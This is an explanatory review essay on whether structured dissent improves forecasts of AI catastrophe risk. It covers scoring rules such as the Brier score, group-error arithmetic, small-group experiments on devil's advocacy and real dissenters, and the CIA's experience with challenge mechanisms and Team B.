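# Does structured dissent improve expert forecasts about advanced AI risk?

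## What structured dissent is and how to tell whether it improves a forecast

Structured dissent means using formal procedures that require a group to challenge a judgment before accepting it. Someone may have to argue the other side, attack a plan as an enemy would, or meet with a person who disagrees to work out why. Intelligence agencies, companies and scientists have all used such procedures. Since 2022, researchers have also tried them on the question of how likely advanced artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe for humanity, which is unusually hard to settle.

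The people who make forecasts about this do not agree even roughly. They come mostly from two groups. Domain experts are specialists in the subject of the forecast, whatever their forecasting record. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accurate short-range forecasts in tournaments. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, describe how the Good Judgment Project created the category: each year it took the most accurate 2 percent of its forecasters in a contest sponsored by the US intelligence community and put them into teams of their own. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought members of both groups together. The participants who worried about AI gave a 20 percent chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the skeptics gave 0.12 percent. (In that study an existential catastrophe meant human extinction or an unrecoverable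 collapse of population or economy.)

Even within one group, the forecast depends heavily on the assumed pace of AI progress. In a May and June 2026 survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2 percent if AI progress stays slow until 2030 and at 10 percent if it is rapid. The survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

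Forecasters usually find out who was right by waiting, but for advanced AI risk the wait is most of a lifetime, and it might not help even then. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a firm that asks someone how likely it is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay for accuracy afterwards. A bankrupt firm can't pay, so the respondent does best to report zero risk whatever they believe. Rewards that arrive after a global catastrophe have the same defect. Anyone who wants to know whether a debate they ran about AI risk helped therefore has to decide what would count as helping, and then find a way to measure it without knowing the outcome.

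### The procedures, and what people hope and fear from them

The simplest procedure is to appoint a devil's advocate, someone assigned to argue against a position regardless of their own view. Authentic dissent comes from someone who does hold the opposing view, and a group can recruit or protect such people. In dialectical inquiry, one side builds a full counter-plan on opposite assumptions and debates it against the original. A red team is a group assigned to attack a plan, system or assessment from an opponent's standpoint. Intelligence analysts use a broader set of structured analytic techniques, which are step-by-step methods for laying out and testing their reasoning, and some of these include a formal challenge.

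Other procedures rely less on attack. In a Delphi exercise, people give anonymous estimates over several rounds and get feedback between rounds, often including each other's reasons. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree on questions, tests and a shared report. People who disagree can also search for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's forecast on the main question. An AI lab can apply several of these procedures to a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

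The main hope is that structured dissent will correct errors. A forecaster who has to answer the best opposing case may find a bad inference or learn a fact that only the other side knew. A further hope is that the camps will then move closer together. Tetlock and colleagues expected that in scored tournaments, participants in polarized debates would make more careful claims, and their probabilities would converge faster once the evidence clearly favored one side. This depends on evidence arriving during the tournament, which won't happen for a forecast about 2100.

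The main fear is that argument entrenches disagreement, because people who must defend a view in front of opponents rehearse the reasons for it and may become more certain of it. The opposite worry is that people give way out of politeness or fatigue and agree on a number that nobody's evidence supports.

### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70 percent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, while a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 either way. The score comes from weather forecasting, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, added the squared differences for rain and for no rain, giving a scale from 0 to 2. Today,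 the score for a yes-or-no event is usually half the original score.

Brier worried about forecasters who study the scoring system when they should be studying the weather. Under this score they gain nothing by it. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is q and reports p. The score they should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The last term does not depend on the report, and (p − q)² is smallest when p equals q. Forecasters therefore get their best expected score by reporting honestly, and false certainty worsens their score on average. Skill can also improve the score. In Brier's example, it rained on three occasions out of ten, and the forecaster scored 0.19 on the original scale. Someone who had said 30 percent every time would have scored 0.42, which is worse.

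Calibration is a narrower property. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which they give 30 percent happen about 30 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Brier compared forecast and observed frequencies in a series of 85 rain forecasts and found that the two were related but that the forecaster should adjust the scale. Good calibration alone does not make a forecast useful. Someone who knows that it rains on 30 percent of days and says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be rainy.

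Measuring calibration or comparing Brier scores fairly takes many resolved forecasts, and a forecast of existential catastrophe is only one. If no such catastrophe happens by 2100, the person who said 20 percent will score 0.04 and the person who said 0.12 percent will score about 0.000001. The skeptic will have the better score, even though the worried forecaster also thought this outcome was the most likely.

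### Why agreement is not accuracy

A group has a forecast of its own only after aggregation, which means combining separate forecasts into one, for example by taking the mean or the median. When the group forecast is the mean, an exact identity ties its error to the errors of the members:

group's squared error = members' average squared error − variance of their forecasts

For n forecasts pᵢ with mean p̄ and outcome y, this is

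(p̄ − y)² = (1/n) Σ(pᵢ − y)² − (1/n) Σ(pᵢ − p̄)².

The identity follows from writing each member's miss, pᵢ − y, as (pᵢ − p̄) + (p̄ − y), squaring it and averaging over the members. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean add up to zero. Krogh and Vedelsby derived the identity for committees of neural networks in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, and *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) gives the version for a single yes-or-no question. The identity need not hold exactly for medians, which studies of AI risk often report.

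For example, two forecasters might give probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 to an event that later happens. Their average forecast is 0.5, so the group's squared error is 0.25. Their individual squared errors are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. The difference of 0.09 is the variance of their forecasts. The table shows how several possible discussions would change these numbers.

| What happens | Forecasts | Group error | Average individual error | Variance |
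|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.09 |
| Both move to the middle | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Only the first moves | 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Only the second moves | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Both settle a little low | 0.45 and 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Both harden | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.16 |

If both forecasters move to 0.5, their individual forecasts improve on average, but the group forecast doesn't change. If only the first moves, to 0.6, the group error falls to 0.09. If only the second moves, down to 0.4, the gap between them shrinks by the same amount, but the group error nearly doubles. The change in the gap therefore doesn't show whether the discussion improved the group forecast. If both settle at 0.45, the individual forecasts improve on average while the group forecast gets worse.

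That last combination is common in practice. *Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (Pilgrim and Becker, 2024) states the identity in terms of change: the change in average individual error equals the change in group error plus the change in variance. The paper reanalyzes 2,236 trials from six earlier experiments, in which groups made numeric estimates before and after either communication or a control period without it. Variance fell in 90 percent of the trials. People who revised their estimates tended to improve. In free discussion and in evenly connected networks, they did so even when the group's average got worse. In networks built around a few central people, those who revised did no better than chance when the group's average got worse.

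So "participants became more accurate" is a weaker finding than it sounds. Whenever people move toward each other and the mean stays put, arithmetic delivers it. To improve the group forecast, a discussion has to move the mean, and in Pilgrim and Becker's model that depends on who has influence. The group tends to gain when members near the truth pull harder than members who are merely near the average. (Too strong a pull can carry the mean past the truth and out the other side.)

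More variance does not by itself lower a group's error, because the members' own errors may grow along with it, as they do when both forecasters in the table harden. Groups therefore should not cultivate disagreement for its own sake. *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes that the identity guarantees only that the group's error never exceeds the average individual error. The group can still do worse than most of its members. If three people give 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 to an event that happens, their average of 0.63 is worse than two of the three forecasts.

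One useful property of disagreement, which Krogh and Vedelsby noticed, is that anyone can measure it before knowing the truth. Because the group's error cannot be negative, the members' average error must be at least as large as the variance of their forecasts. The variance sets no upper limit on that error, so people who learned from the same material can agree closely and be wrong together. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with panels of AI forecasting agents. On one prediction-market question, agents with identical documents fixed on the same misleading one and converged on a wrong forecast, with a Brier score of 0.46. When the researchers divided some of the documents among the agents, one agent kept an independent reading and its argument corrected the others, which brought the score down to 0.07. This is a single chosen question, but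 across the researchers' tests, most of the benefit of deliberation disappeared when every agent had the same evidence.

### Four outcomes and three kinds of movement

A procedure for dissent can succeed in four ways, and success in one does not imply success in another:

- Individual forecasts get better, meaning that the members' average error falls.
- The group forecast gets better, meaning that the error of the combined forecast falls.
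- Disagreement gets smaller.
- Opponents understand each other better, so that each side can state the other's reasons, or predict its answers, more accurately than before.

Researchers can measure disagreement and understanding as soon as the discussion ends, but they can't measure either kind of accuracy until they know the outcome. In forecasts about AI risk, a drop in disagreement is therefore easy to report and to mistake for a gain in accuracy.

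Convergence means that the distance between two sides' forecasts shrinks. Persistence means that their disagreement stays about the same size after discussion. The standard example of persistence is the 2022 tournament on existential risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of argument did not materially move either side. Entrenchment means that discussion makes views more extreme or more confident. Forecasters also read the news, so without a comparison group that had no discussion, it is hard to tell whether discussion caused the change.

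When probabilities are very small, whether two groups appear to converge can depend on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. Suppose the worried camp stays at 20 percent while the skeptics raise their estimate tenfold, from 0.12 to 1.2 percent. The gap narrows only slightly in percentage points, from 19.9 to 18.8, but the ratio between the two estimates falls from about 167 to about 17.

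### What can stand in for accuracy

If nobody can score a forecast about long-run risk, the obvious substitute is to score related forecasts that resolve soon. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) describe a trade-off between rigor and relevance. Questions with quick, clear answers tend to have a debatable link to the long-run risk, while questions that plainly matter may take decades to resolve. They propose collecting clusters of early indicators that each correlate with the long-run outcome but not much with one another. With short-range questions, forecasters also can't excuse a miss by saying that the event almost happened or that it still will, two excuses that Tetlock and colleagues list.

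The 2022 tournament allowed a first test of whether accuracy on short-range questions is related to beliefs about long-range risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. Participants' accuracy on those questions had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-run risks. Superforecasters and domain experts scored about equally well overall, and individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat simple rules such as "nothing will change." Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four benchmarks, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6 percent to the progress that occurred, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent.

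The result on AI favors the experts, but applying it to forecasts of catastrophe requires further argument. Someone can expect fast progress and still think that people will manage it safely. A forecaster can also be right about the next three years for reasons that have no bearing on the following seventy. Short-range questions test whether a person understands the field's current progress, but much of the dispute about AI risk is about what happens after that progress.

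Another substitute is coherence, meaning that a person's probabilities are consistent with each other, which can be checked without waiting for any outcome. The chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 cannot exceed the chance by 2100, and neither can exceed the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by the same date. Someone who gives 2 percent if AI progress is slow and 10 percent if it is rapid, and who thinks those two cases are equally likely and the only ones, must give 6 percent overall. Any inconsistency that a discussion exposes is a mistake, but coherence doesn't show that a forecast is accurate. A forecaster at 0.12 percent and another at 20 percent may both have consistent beliefs, even though at least one of them is far from the best estimate.

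The most ambitious substitute for scoring forecasts against outcomes is to score people on how well they predict other people's forecasts. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with strong records into separate groups and asking each forecaster to predict the other group's median. If forecasters expect the other group to try hard to find the right answer, their best way to predict its median is to try hard to find the right answer too. Forecasters get feedback within days, even on a question about 2100.

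There is some evidence that reciprocal scoring works. Karger and colleagues recruited 1,284 people online and randomly assigned them to three conditions to forecast questions with checkable answers. Those under reciprocal scoring were as accurate as those scored on real outcomes, and both groups did better than a control group with no incentive for accuracy. But Lehmann notes that the reciprocal scoring group predicted the forecasts of a separate panel of superforecasters rather than each other's. This limits the result, because they may well have treated that panel as a stand-in for the truth, and nobody has a track record on AI risk that would earn the same trust. Lehmann reviewed more than 25 schemes for eliciting beliefs that cannot be checked and judges the evidence for them in general to be sparse and weak.

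Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers can discourage research. Karger and colleagues imagine three forecasters who win a prize if they give the same estimate of how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. If all three say zero, they all win, and none of them gains by doing any research. Karger and colleagues suggest including people known to work hard at the question. The reward also discourages forecasters from using private knowledge. A forecaster who has read an important article in an untranslated language should ignore it if the other group will not have seen it. Lehmann gives a similar example from simpler matching games, in which a player recognizes a photograph of an Iberian lynx but types "lynx" because the other player will type that. Large teams reduce this problem because someone on the other side is more likely to have the same knowledge. If each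 of 50 opponents has an independent 10 percent chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is about half a percent.

Readers can also confuse a forecast of other people's opinions with a probability of the event itself. Comments under *Introducing LEAP*, the post that launched the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, discuss one such case. The institute revised its wording after readers objected that it had presented forecasts of opinion as probabilities of the event.

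Reciprocal scores measure how well people predict each other's forecasts, so a rise after a structured debate is poor evidence of accuracy. People who learn each other's numbers in a discussion will predict them better, whether or not anyone has come nearer the truth. A lone dissenter who is right but persuades no one will score badly if they report what they believe. Higher scores are better evidence that the camps have come to understand each other, since the other side's forecast is the correct answer when testing that understanding.

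## Assigned critics and real dissenters in group experiments

Researchers have tested assigned dissent in small groups for about fifty years, mostly as a way for companies to plan strategy. Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, counts 52 studies since Richard Mason published the first well-known one, on dialectical inquiry, in 1969. The participants were mostly students, and a typical task was to read about a company and recommend what it should do. The groups seldom gave probabilities, but the experiments compared groups with and without a critic.

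### How the two procedures run

*Dialectical Approach*, a handbook page from the University of Udine, describes a version of devil's advocacy in which a manager presents a finished plan and an appointed critic studies it for inconsistencies, inaccuracies and irrelevant material. The critic reports the faults in writing or confronts the manager with them in a meeting while the decision makers watch, but does not have to propose an alternative. The decision makers then accept the plan, change it or start again.

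In dialectical inquiry, a group develops two plans. In the usual laboratory version, a group of four splits into pairs. The first pair writes down its recommendations and the assumptions behind them. The second pair receives this document, reverses the assumptions and builds a plan based on the reversed assumptions. The pairs debate, agree on which assumptions to keep, and write a joint plan based on those. In devil's advocacy, the second pair receives the same document but returns only a critique. The first pair revises, and the exchange continues until both pairs accept the result.

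Suppose the first pair wants to build a second factory because it expects demand to grow. A devil's advocate might object that the sales figures come from one unusually good year. A pair doing dialectical inquiry has to assume that demand will shrink and work out what the company should do then, such as sell its existing factory.

Experimenters compare these procedures with two others. In a consensus group, members talk freely until they agree. In the expert approach, decision makers work from staff experts' analysis and proposal, which nobody challenges.

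### Does an assigned critic help?

The best-known experiment is by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986), who compared dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy and consensus in groups working on a business case. Judges rated the recommendations and underlying assumptions from both dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy above those from consensus, and they rated the assumptions from dialectical inquiry highest. In a questionnaire, members of the consensus groups reported being more satisfied, more accepting of their decisions and more eager to work together again.

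A later analysis, Schweiger and Sandberg's (1989) *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared each group's product with what its members had produced alone. Groups using either conflict method did significantly better than their average member, but consensus groups did not. The gain had to come from the discussion, because a written plan has no arithmetic guarantee of outperforming the average member, as an average of forecasts does.

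In 1990 Charles Schwenk statistically combined the experiments in a meta-analysis. Devil's advocacy beat the expert approach. Dialectical inquiry did not beat the expert approach on ill-structured tasks, meaning problems with no agreed method of solution, and neither conflict method reliably beat the other. In some experiments from this period, participants did not debate at all. Those in *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, for instance, received the expert, devil's advocate or dialectical treatment on paper or on videotape and then wrote their own recommendations. Such a result shows that reading a critique can help someone think, but it is little evidence of what happens when people argue.

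Later experiments did not settle the ranking:

- Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, found that devil's advocacy groups considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups using dialectical inquiry or the expert approach.
- Stone, Sivitanides and Magro (1994), in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, studied 25 groups. Devil's advocacy led to better assumptions than dialectical inquiry but took longer. When the members scored low on a measure of complex thinking, devil's advocacy groups produced worse recommendations than all the others.
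- Chanin and Simko (1991), in *The Boundaries Extended*, repeated the 1986 design with a computerized business game, using 16 groups of students and 8 groups of managers. Dialectical inquiry groups spent more on factories and research than the rest, and participants liked the conflict methods better than consensus, the reverse of the 1986 result.
- *A Comparison of Three Group Decision-Making Strategies* (2002), a dissertation, found no significant differences in decision quality, conflict or commitment.

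None of these results is conclusive. The dissertation had 72 students but only 12 groups, four per method, so it could have detected only a very large effect. Chanin and Simko counted higher spending on plant and research as better long-term planning, but a company can easily spend too much on both.

Fjermestad's review reports that the experiments favor devil's advocacy, while case studies inside organizations favor dialectical inquiry. One likely reason is that the two kinds of study measured different things. In 1978, *An Evaluation of the Effectiveness of Dialectical Inquiry Systems* pointed out that field studies had recorded positive reactions to dialectical inquiry without showing that it improved plans or objective performance. A debate can make people feel thorough without improving their decision. In Fjermestad's (2005) *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict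 and Consensus Approaches*, an experiment with online groups, those using dialectical inquiry thought they had evaluated the problem in more depth than consensus groups did, but their decisions were no more effective.

### The same words from a role-player and a real dissenter

Schwenk compared having an assigned critic with having none. Charlan Nemeth, a social psychologist at Berkeley, asked whether an assigned critic works as well as someone who really disagrees. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) includes Nemeth's own account of two experiments designed to answer this.

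In the first experiment, four people sat at a table separated by partitions and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, choosing among eight bands that ran from under $75,000 to over $525,000. Every participant initially favored an award below $150,000. The messages each participant saw from the other three had been written in advance. In one condition, all three agreed with the participant. In the other two conditions, one of the three argued for a high award, and the participant believed either that this was the person's own opinion or that the experimenter had asked the person to argue for it. The arguments had the same wording in both of these conditions.

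Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case, and the researchers coded each thought by whether it was the participant's own or a paraphrase, and by which side it favored. People who had faced a real dissenter produced the most thoughts of their own and considered both sides about equally. People who had faced a devil's advocate produced more thoughts supporting the position they already held. Psychologists call this bolstering, and it resembles the entrenchment that critics of debate fear. Because the measure was a list of thoughts, the result does not show that anyone became more confident or settled on a worse award. A case like this also has no correct award to compare with.

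The second experiment makes it hard to maintain the obvious explanation, that real disagreement is evidence. On this account, someone who has honestly reached a different conclusion from the same facts gives others a reason to look again, whereas a role-player's objection shows only that the experimenter gave an instruction. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own view was unknown, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to believe it. An accomplice typed the same scripted comments in every condition while the group discussed a management problem over eight rounds. The participants then proposed as many solutions as they could.

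The real dissenter led people to propose more solutions, and more creative ones, than any of the three devil's advocates. Results did not differ among the three, so it made no difference whether the group knew that the critic believed the argument. Asking a sincere dissenter to play devil's advocate removed the benefit.

Nemeth's post hoc explanation is that people engage differently with someone playing a part, since there is no point in trying to persuade an actor. This fits the data, but neither experiment tested it directly. The researchers also counted solutions and coded their quality, which is far from measuring accuracy, since a group can list many good ideas and still choose the wrong one.

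The two bodies of work conflict less than they seem to, because an assigned critic can be better than an unchallenged expert report and still worse than a real opponent. The assigned critics also did different jobs. In the business experiments, they wrote a critique that the group had to answer before it could finish, while in Nemeth's they made comments in a chat that others could ignore. In an interview with Schlitz, in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth described a more demanding exercise at an investment firm. After deciding to buy a stock, the firm spends several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong, then defends them under questioning. Nemeth called this about as close to real dissent as a group can get without a dissenter.

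### Hidden profiles

Experimenters need a task with a right answer to test whether dissent makes groups more accurate. They often use a hidden profile, in which they divide the facts among the members so that each person's share points to the wrong option. The members can identify the best option only by pooling what they know.

Groups are bad at pooling facts that only some members know. In the original experiment by Garold Stasser and William Titus (1985), 83 percent of groups chose the best option when every member had all the facts, compared with 18 percent when the facts were divided among members. One reason is that members often decide by comparing preferences before they have gone through the evidence. Another is that more people can bring up a fact everyone knows, and the group repeats it more often once someone does.

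Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, used such a task to test the effect of disagreement itself. They asked 447 students, in groups of three, to choose a pilot for an airline from four candidates. Candidate C had seven strengths and three weaknesses, and each of the others had four strengths and six weaknesses. Each member read about all three of C's weaknesses but only three of its strengths, one that the whole group saw and two that no one else did. For each rival, each member read about all four strengths but only two of the weaknesses, which no one else saw. In a pretest, 87 percent of people with the full information chose C, compared with 11 percent of those with one member's share.

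The students studied their sheets, named a favorite candidate and handed everything in. The researchers used these favorites to form groups whose members agreed or disagreed. They told every group that its members held different facts and that one candidate was clearly best, and they required a unanimous choice. The analysis covered 135 groups.

| Group before discussion | Groups | Chose the best candidate |
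|---|---|---|
| Every member had all the facts | 19 | 100% |
| All favored the same wrong candidate | 28 | 7% |
| Disagreed, and nobody favored the best candidate | 46 | 26% |
| Disagreed, and one member favored the best candidate | 42 | 62% |

Twelve of the 46 groups in the third row chose a candidate whom none of their members had wanted. No vote or average of their opinions could have produced that answer. The groups with disagreement talked for about 26 minutes and brought up 71 percent of the available facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 percent for the others. It did not matter whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with each other.

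The statistical evidence for the third row is weak, however. Two of the 28 groups that began in agreement found the best candidate, and if one more had done so, the difference would no longer have been significant at the usual level. The evidence for the advantage of having a member who was right from the start is much stronger. But the researchers could not assign people to favor C, so they used those who had picked C from the same unpromising share of facts, and these people may have been unusual in other ways.

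Other results are mixed. Stasser and Titus also tried to create disagreement, but only 12 percent of their divided groups were correct, against 24 percent of the united ones. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues suggest that the attempt to create disagreement mostly failed, because at most 15 of the 57 groups ended up with the intended pattern of preferences. Klocke (2007) found that real disagreement improved decisions when the group received no other help. Two training exercises in the same experiment got groups to discuss more of the facts but did not improve their decisions. Researchers agree less on how disagreement helps than on whether it does. Klocke found that it made people more partial in what they told each other and less partial in how they judged what they heard, whereas the 2006 experiment found that it made discussion less partial.

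Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that groups using devil's advocacy made better decisions on a hidden-profile task than groups in free discussion. This is important evidence against the view that role-played dissent is useless, because the task had a correct answer. But the devil's advocacy groups had more personal conflict. Based on similar experiments, the researchers also expected a smaller benefit when the profile is harder to uncover.

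### Combining real disagreement with an assigned critic

Two experiments varied both assigned and real dissent. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, put 201 employees and managers into groups of three that either agreed at the start or had a majority and a minority. Some groups of each type also used devil's advocacy. The researchers measured whether groups sought out information that supported the option they already preferred. Real disagreement prevented this bias better than a devil's advocate did, partly through its effect on the group's confidence. Using working adults rather than students is a strength, but the study again measured how people searched for information, not whether they chose well.

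Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied escalation, the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or put even more into it. Groups of three made repeated decisions about how to divide money between two alternatives. Escalation fell in groups whose members disagreed at the start and that also used a devil's advocate. The combination may work because the assigned role makes it acceptable for a real minority to keep talking, but the experiment does not establish that. Less escalation is also not always an improvement, since sticking with a project after a loss is sometimes the right choice.

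### Disagreement without a procedure

Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller (2018), in *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, combined data from 78 articles on real disagreement among top managers over their firm's strategy, and concluded that such dissent harms organizations. It damages relationships among the managers and disrupts how they exchange and combine information, a process that disagreement improved in the pilot-selection task.

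Some of this association may be reverse causation, because managers of a struggling firm have more to disagree about. The settings also differ in ways that could reverse the effect. The students choosing a pilot had no history with each other and nothing to gain from a particular candidate. They shared one goal and parted after less than an hour of discussion. Executives who disagree about strategy may be fighting over whose division gets the money, and they have to keep working together afterwards. De Dreu and Weingart (2003), reviewing research on conflict in teams, note that the benefit of disagreeing before a discussion disappears quickly as the conflict intensifies.

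A formal procedure limits conflict by fixing the question, specifying who should attack what, and ending at a set point. Members can also treat an objection as part of someone's job. There was still dissatisfaction in the 1986 experiment and personal conflict in Waddell's groups. To limit conflict further, Chanin and Simko proposed that each side present the other side's plan in the debate, so that nobody defends their own work, but their experiments did not test this.

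### How close these tasks come to forecasting

The experiments most like forecasting give the least support to either devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry. In these older studies, people repeatedly predicted a number from several cues and learned the true value after each attempt, so researchers could score the predictions for accuracy, as they score forecasts. Schweiger and Finger (1984) note that much of the early comparison between the two methods used this design, and they call the findings equivocal. Their own results suggested that the order in which people received the material could affect the outcome, which cast doubt on how earlier researchers had run both procedures.

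Hidden profiles have correct answers, and once the members have shared enough facts, they can see that candidate C is best and convince each other. Even after pooling everything known about advanced AI, people making a forecast about 2100 may reasonably disagree about how much each consideration counts.

The benefit should also depend on how much each member knows that the others don't. The AI agents that Li and colleagues tested gained little from deliberation when they all had the same documents. If two forecasters have read the same papers and their forecasts still differ by a factor of a hundred, a missing fact probably doesn't explain most of the difference. A debate between a machine-learning specialist and a generalist forecaster should help more, since each may know things the other doesn't.

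The participants had also formed their opinions only minutes earlier. A student who has just read a sheet about four imaginary pilots gives up a favorite easily, while someone who has worked on AI risk for ten years has a reputation, and perhaps a career, tied to their forecast. Most of these groups had to reach a joint decision, whereas forecasting panels, including Delphi exercises, can let every member keep a separate estimate. Experiments that require unanimity therefore cannot show whether dissent would bring members' probabilities closer together or push them further apart.

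## Dissent in intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies have used structured dissent for decades. Their analysts resemble AI risk forecasters more than business students do, because they work on one subject for years, hold settled views about it, and may wait a long time to learn whether they were right. But the agencies have rarely measured whether dissent made their judgments more accurate. Most of the public evidence comes from histories of famous failures and a few controlled tests of methods that analysts now learn.

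### The CIA's search for a challenge mechanism

On October 3, 1973, the CIA relayed a Syrian officer's explanation that Syrian forces were massing opposite Israel because the Syrians feared an Israeli attack. The next day, US intelligence agencies jointly reported that a major war was unlikely in the immediate future. In its bulletin for October 6, the CIA reasoned that a military adventure would be suicidal for Syria's normally cautious president. Egypt and Syria attacked that day. In a special estimate also dated October 6, analysts predicted that heavy fighting would last no more than a week, but the war went on for almost three.

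William Colby had become director of central intelligence only a month earlier. In a memo to Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, he accepted that the agencies had failed to give a clear warning, more because they misread the facts than because they lacked them. He said the agencies would somehow have to build "an automatic challenge" to the consensus into their work.

By December, Colby's staff had recommended creating a challenge mechanism outside the agencies. According to the covering memo, everyone would want one, and the disagreement would be over the details. In January 1974 General Daniel Graham, Colby's deputy for the wider intelligence community, had a staff member play devil's advocate at a meeting of China analysts, then asked how to make the role permanent. Graham thought it might be especially useful when the agencies had unanimously approved their formal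 joint judgments, called national intelligence estimates, year after year. An annex could present a dissent clearly labeled as artificial.

A review staff then interviewed past and present managers about the idea, and most disliked it. They preferred to settle disagreements early, among the analysts drafting a paper. Some pointed out that many papers had very tight deadlines. Others thought that role-playing pushes people toward increasingly extreme positions, partly because everyone knows it is an act. One senior officer asked what policymakers were supposed to do with an opposing case that the agencies had no grounds to accept. George Carver, who supervised the officers in charge of estimates, thought such a case would confuse policymakers. The review staff noticed that managers were most willing to accept the versions least likely to have a real effect.

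Richard Shryock, who headed the review staff and had led the postmortem on the October failure, thought the challenge should instead help the analysts. In his view, they tended to hold on to preconceptions, reinforce each other's views and lose perspective in the daily flow of reports. A challenger therefore needed a different outlook more than deep knowledge, and ideally would not have read all the current intelligence. In a memo titled "Devilish Advocacy," Carver objected that although majorities are sometimes wrong, it is rash to assume they always are.

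Graham's successor, General Samuel Wilson, proposed a compromise in February 1975. A senior officer would act as devil's advocate, but normally only on papers that were unusually important, clearly controversial or likely to do serious damage if wrong. There is no record that Colby acted on it.

The managers had an interest in this outcome because a challenger would have attacked their papers. Nobody tested their predictions. Still, in Nemeth's later experiments, role-players stimulated less fresh thinking than real dissenters, which supports the managers' complaint about artificiality. Carver's worry about policymakers is also hard to dismiss, because an opposing case without a probability leaves readers to guess how much weight it deserves.

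Formal challenge returned gradually. In 1977 the CIA assigned a panel of senior reviewers to criticize selected papers, and in 1982 that panel called the record of devil's advocacy mixed and recommended trying it on one or two subjects. Two days after the September 11, 2001, attacks, the CIA's director ordered the creation of a "red cell" to think unconventionally and provoke its readers. In 2004, after the agencies had also wrongly reported that Iraq had active weapons programs, Congress required alternative analysis by law. Each major expansion followed a failure rather than evidence that an earlier version had improved forecasts.

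### Team A and Team B

In 1976 the CIA let outsiders write rival assessments of Soviet forces. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, had pressed for this amid growing political opposition to détente, the policy of easing tensions with the Soviet Union. CIA director William Colby deflected the board's first request in 1975, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed.

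The three contests covered Soviet air defenses, missile accuracy and strategic objectives. Analysts who were already updating the main estimate of Soviet nuclear forces formed the A teams. Bush and a committee of the advisory board picked the B teams. The outsiders working on air defenses and missile accuracy cooperated with the analysts and attracted little attention.

The name "Team B" now usually means the third group, led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian. Its members included Graham, who had run the CIA's devil's advocate trial two years earlier. The selectors had looked for people who were more pessimistic about the Soviet threat than the agencies were. Team B concluded that Soviet leaders were seeking military superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war. It accused the CIA of assuming that those leaders reasoned as Americans would. The report soon leaked, and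 opponents of détente used it to support their case.

Some of Team B's more specific judgments were wrong. It expected the Soviet Union to have perhaps 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, about twice the actual number. Team B also found no sign that the Soviets had deployed a way to detect submarines without listening for them. It suggested that they might already have deployed such a system in secret, rather than treating the lack of signs as evidence against one. No evidence can lower an estimate of the threat if failing to find a weapon counts as a sign of danger, just as finding one does.

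Team B's members believed what they wrote, so artificial dissent cannot explain these errors. The errors more likely arose because the selectors chose people for their conclusions and then gave them a question about intentions, which is very hard to settle. The groups studying missile accuracy and air defenses had narrower, more technical questions, and their dissent was more constructive. Three contests are far too few to separate the effect of the question from that of the people, but the comparison suggests that dissent is more useful on specific questions than on broad ones.

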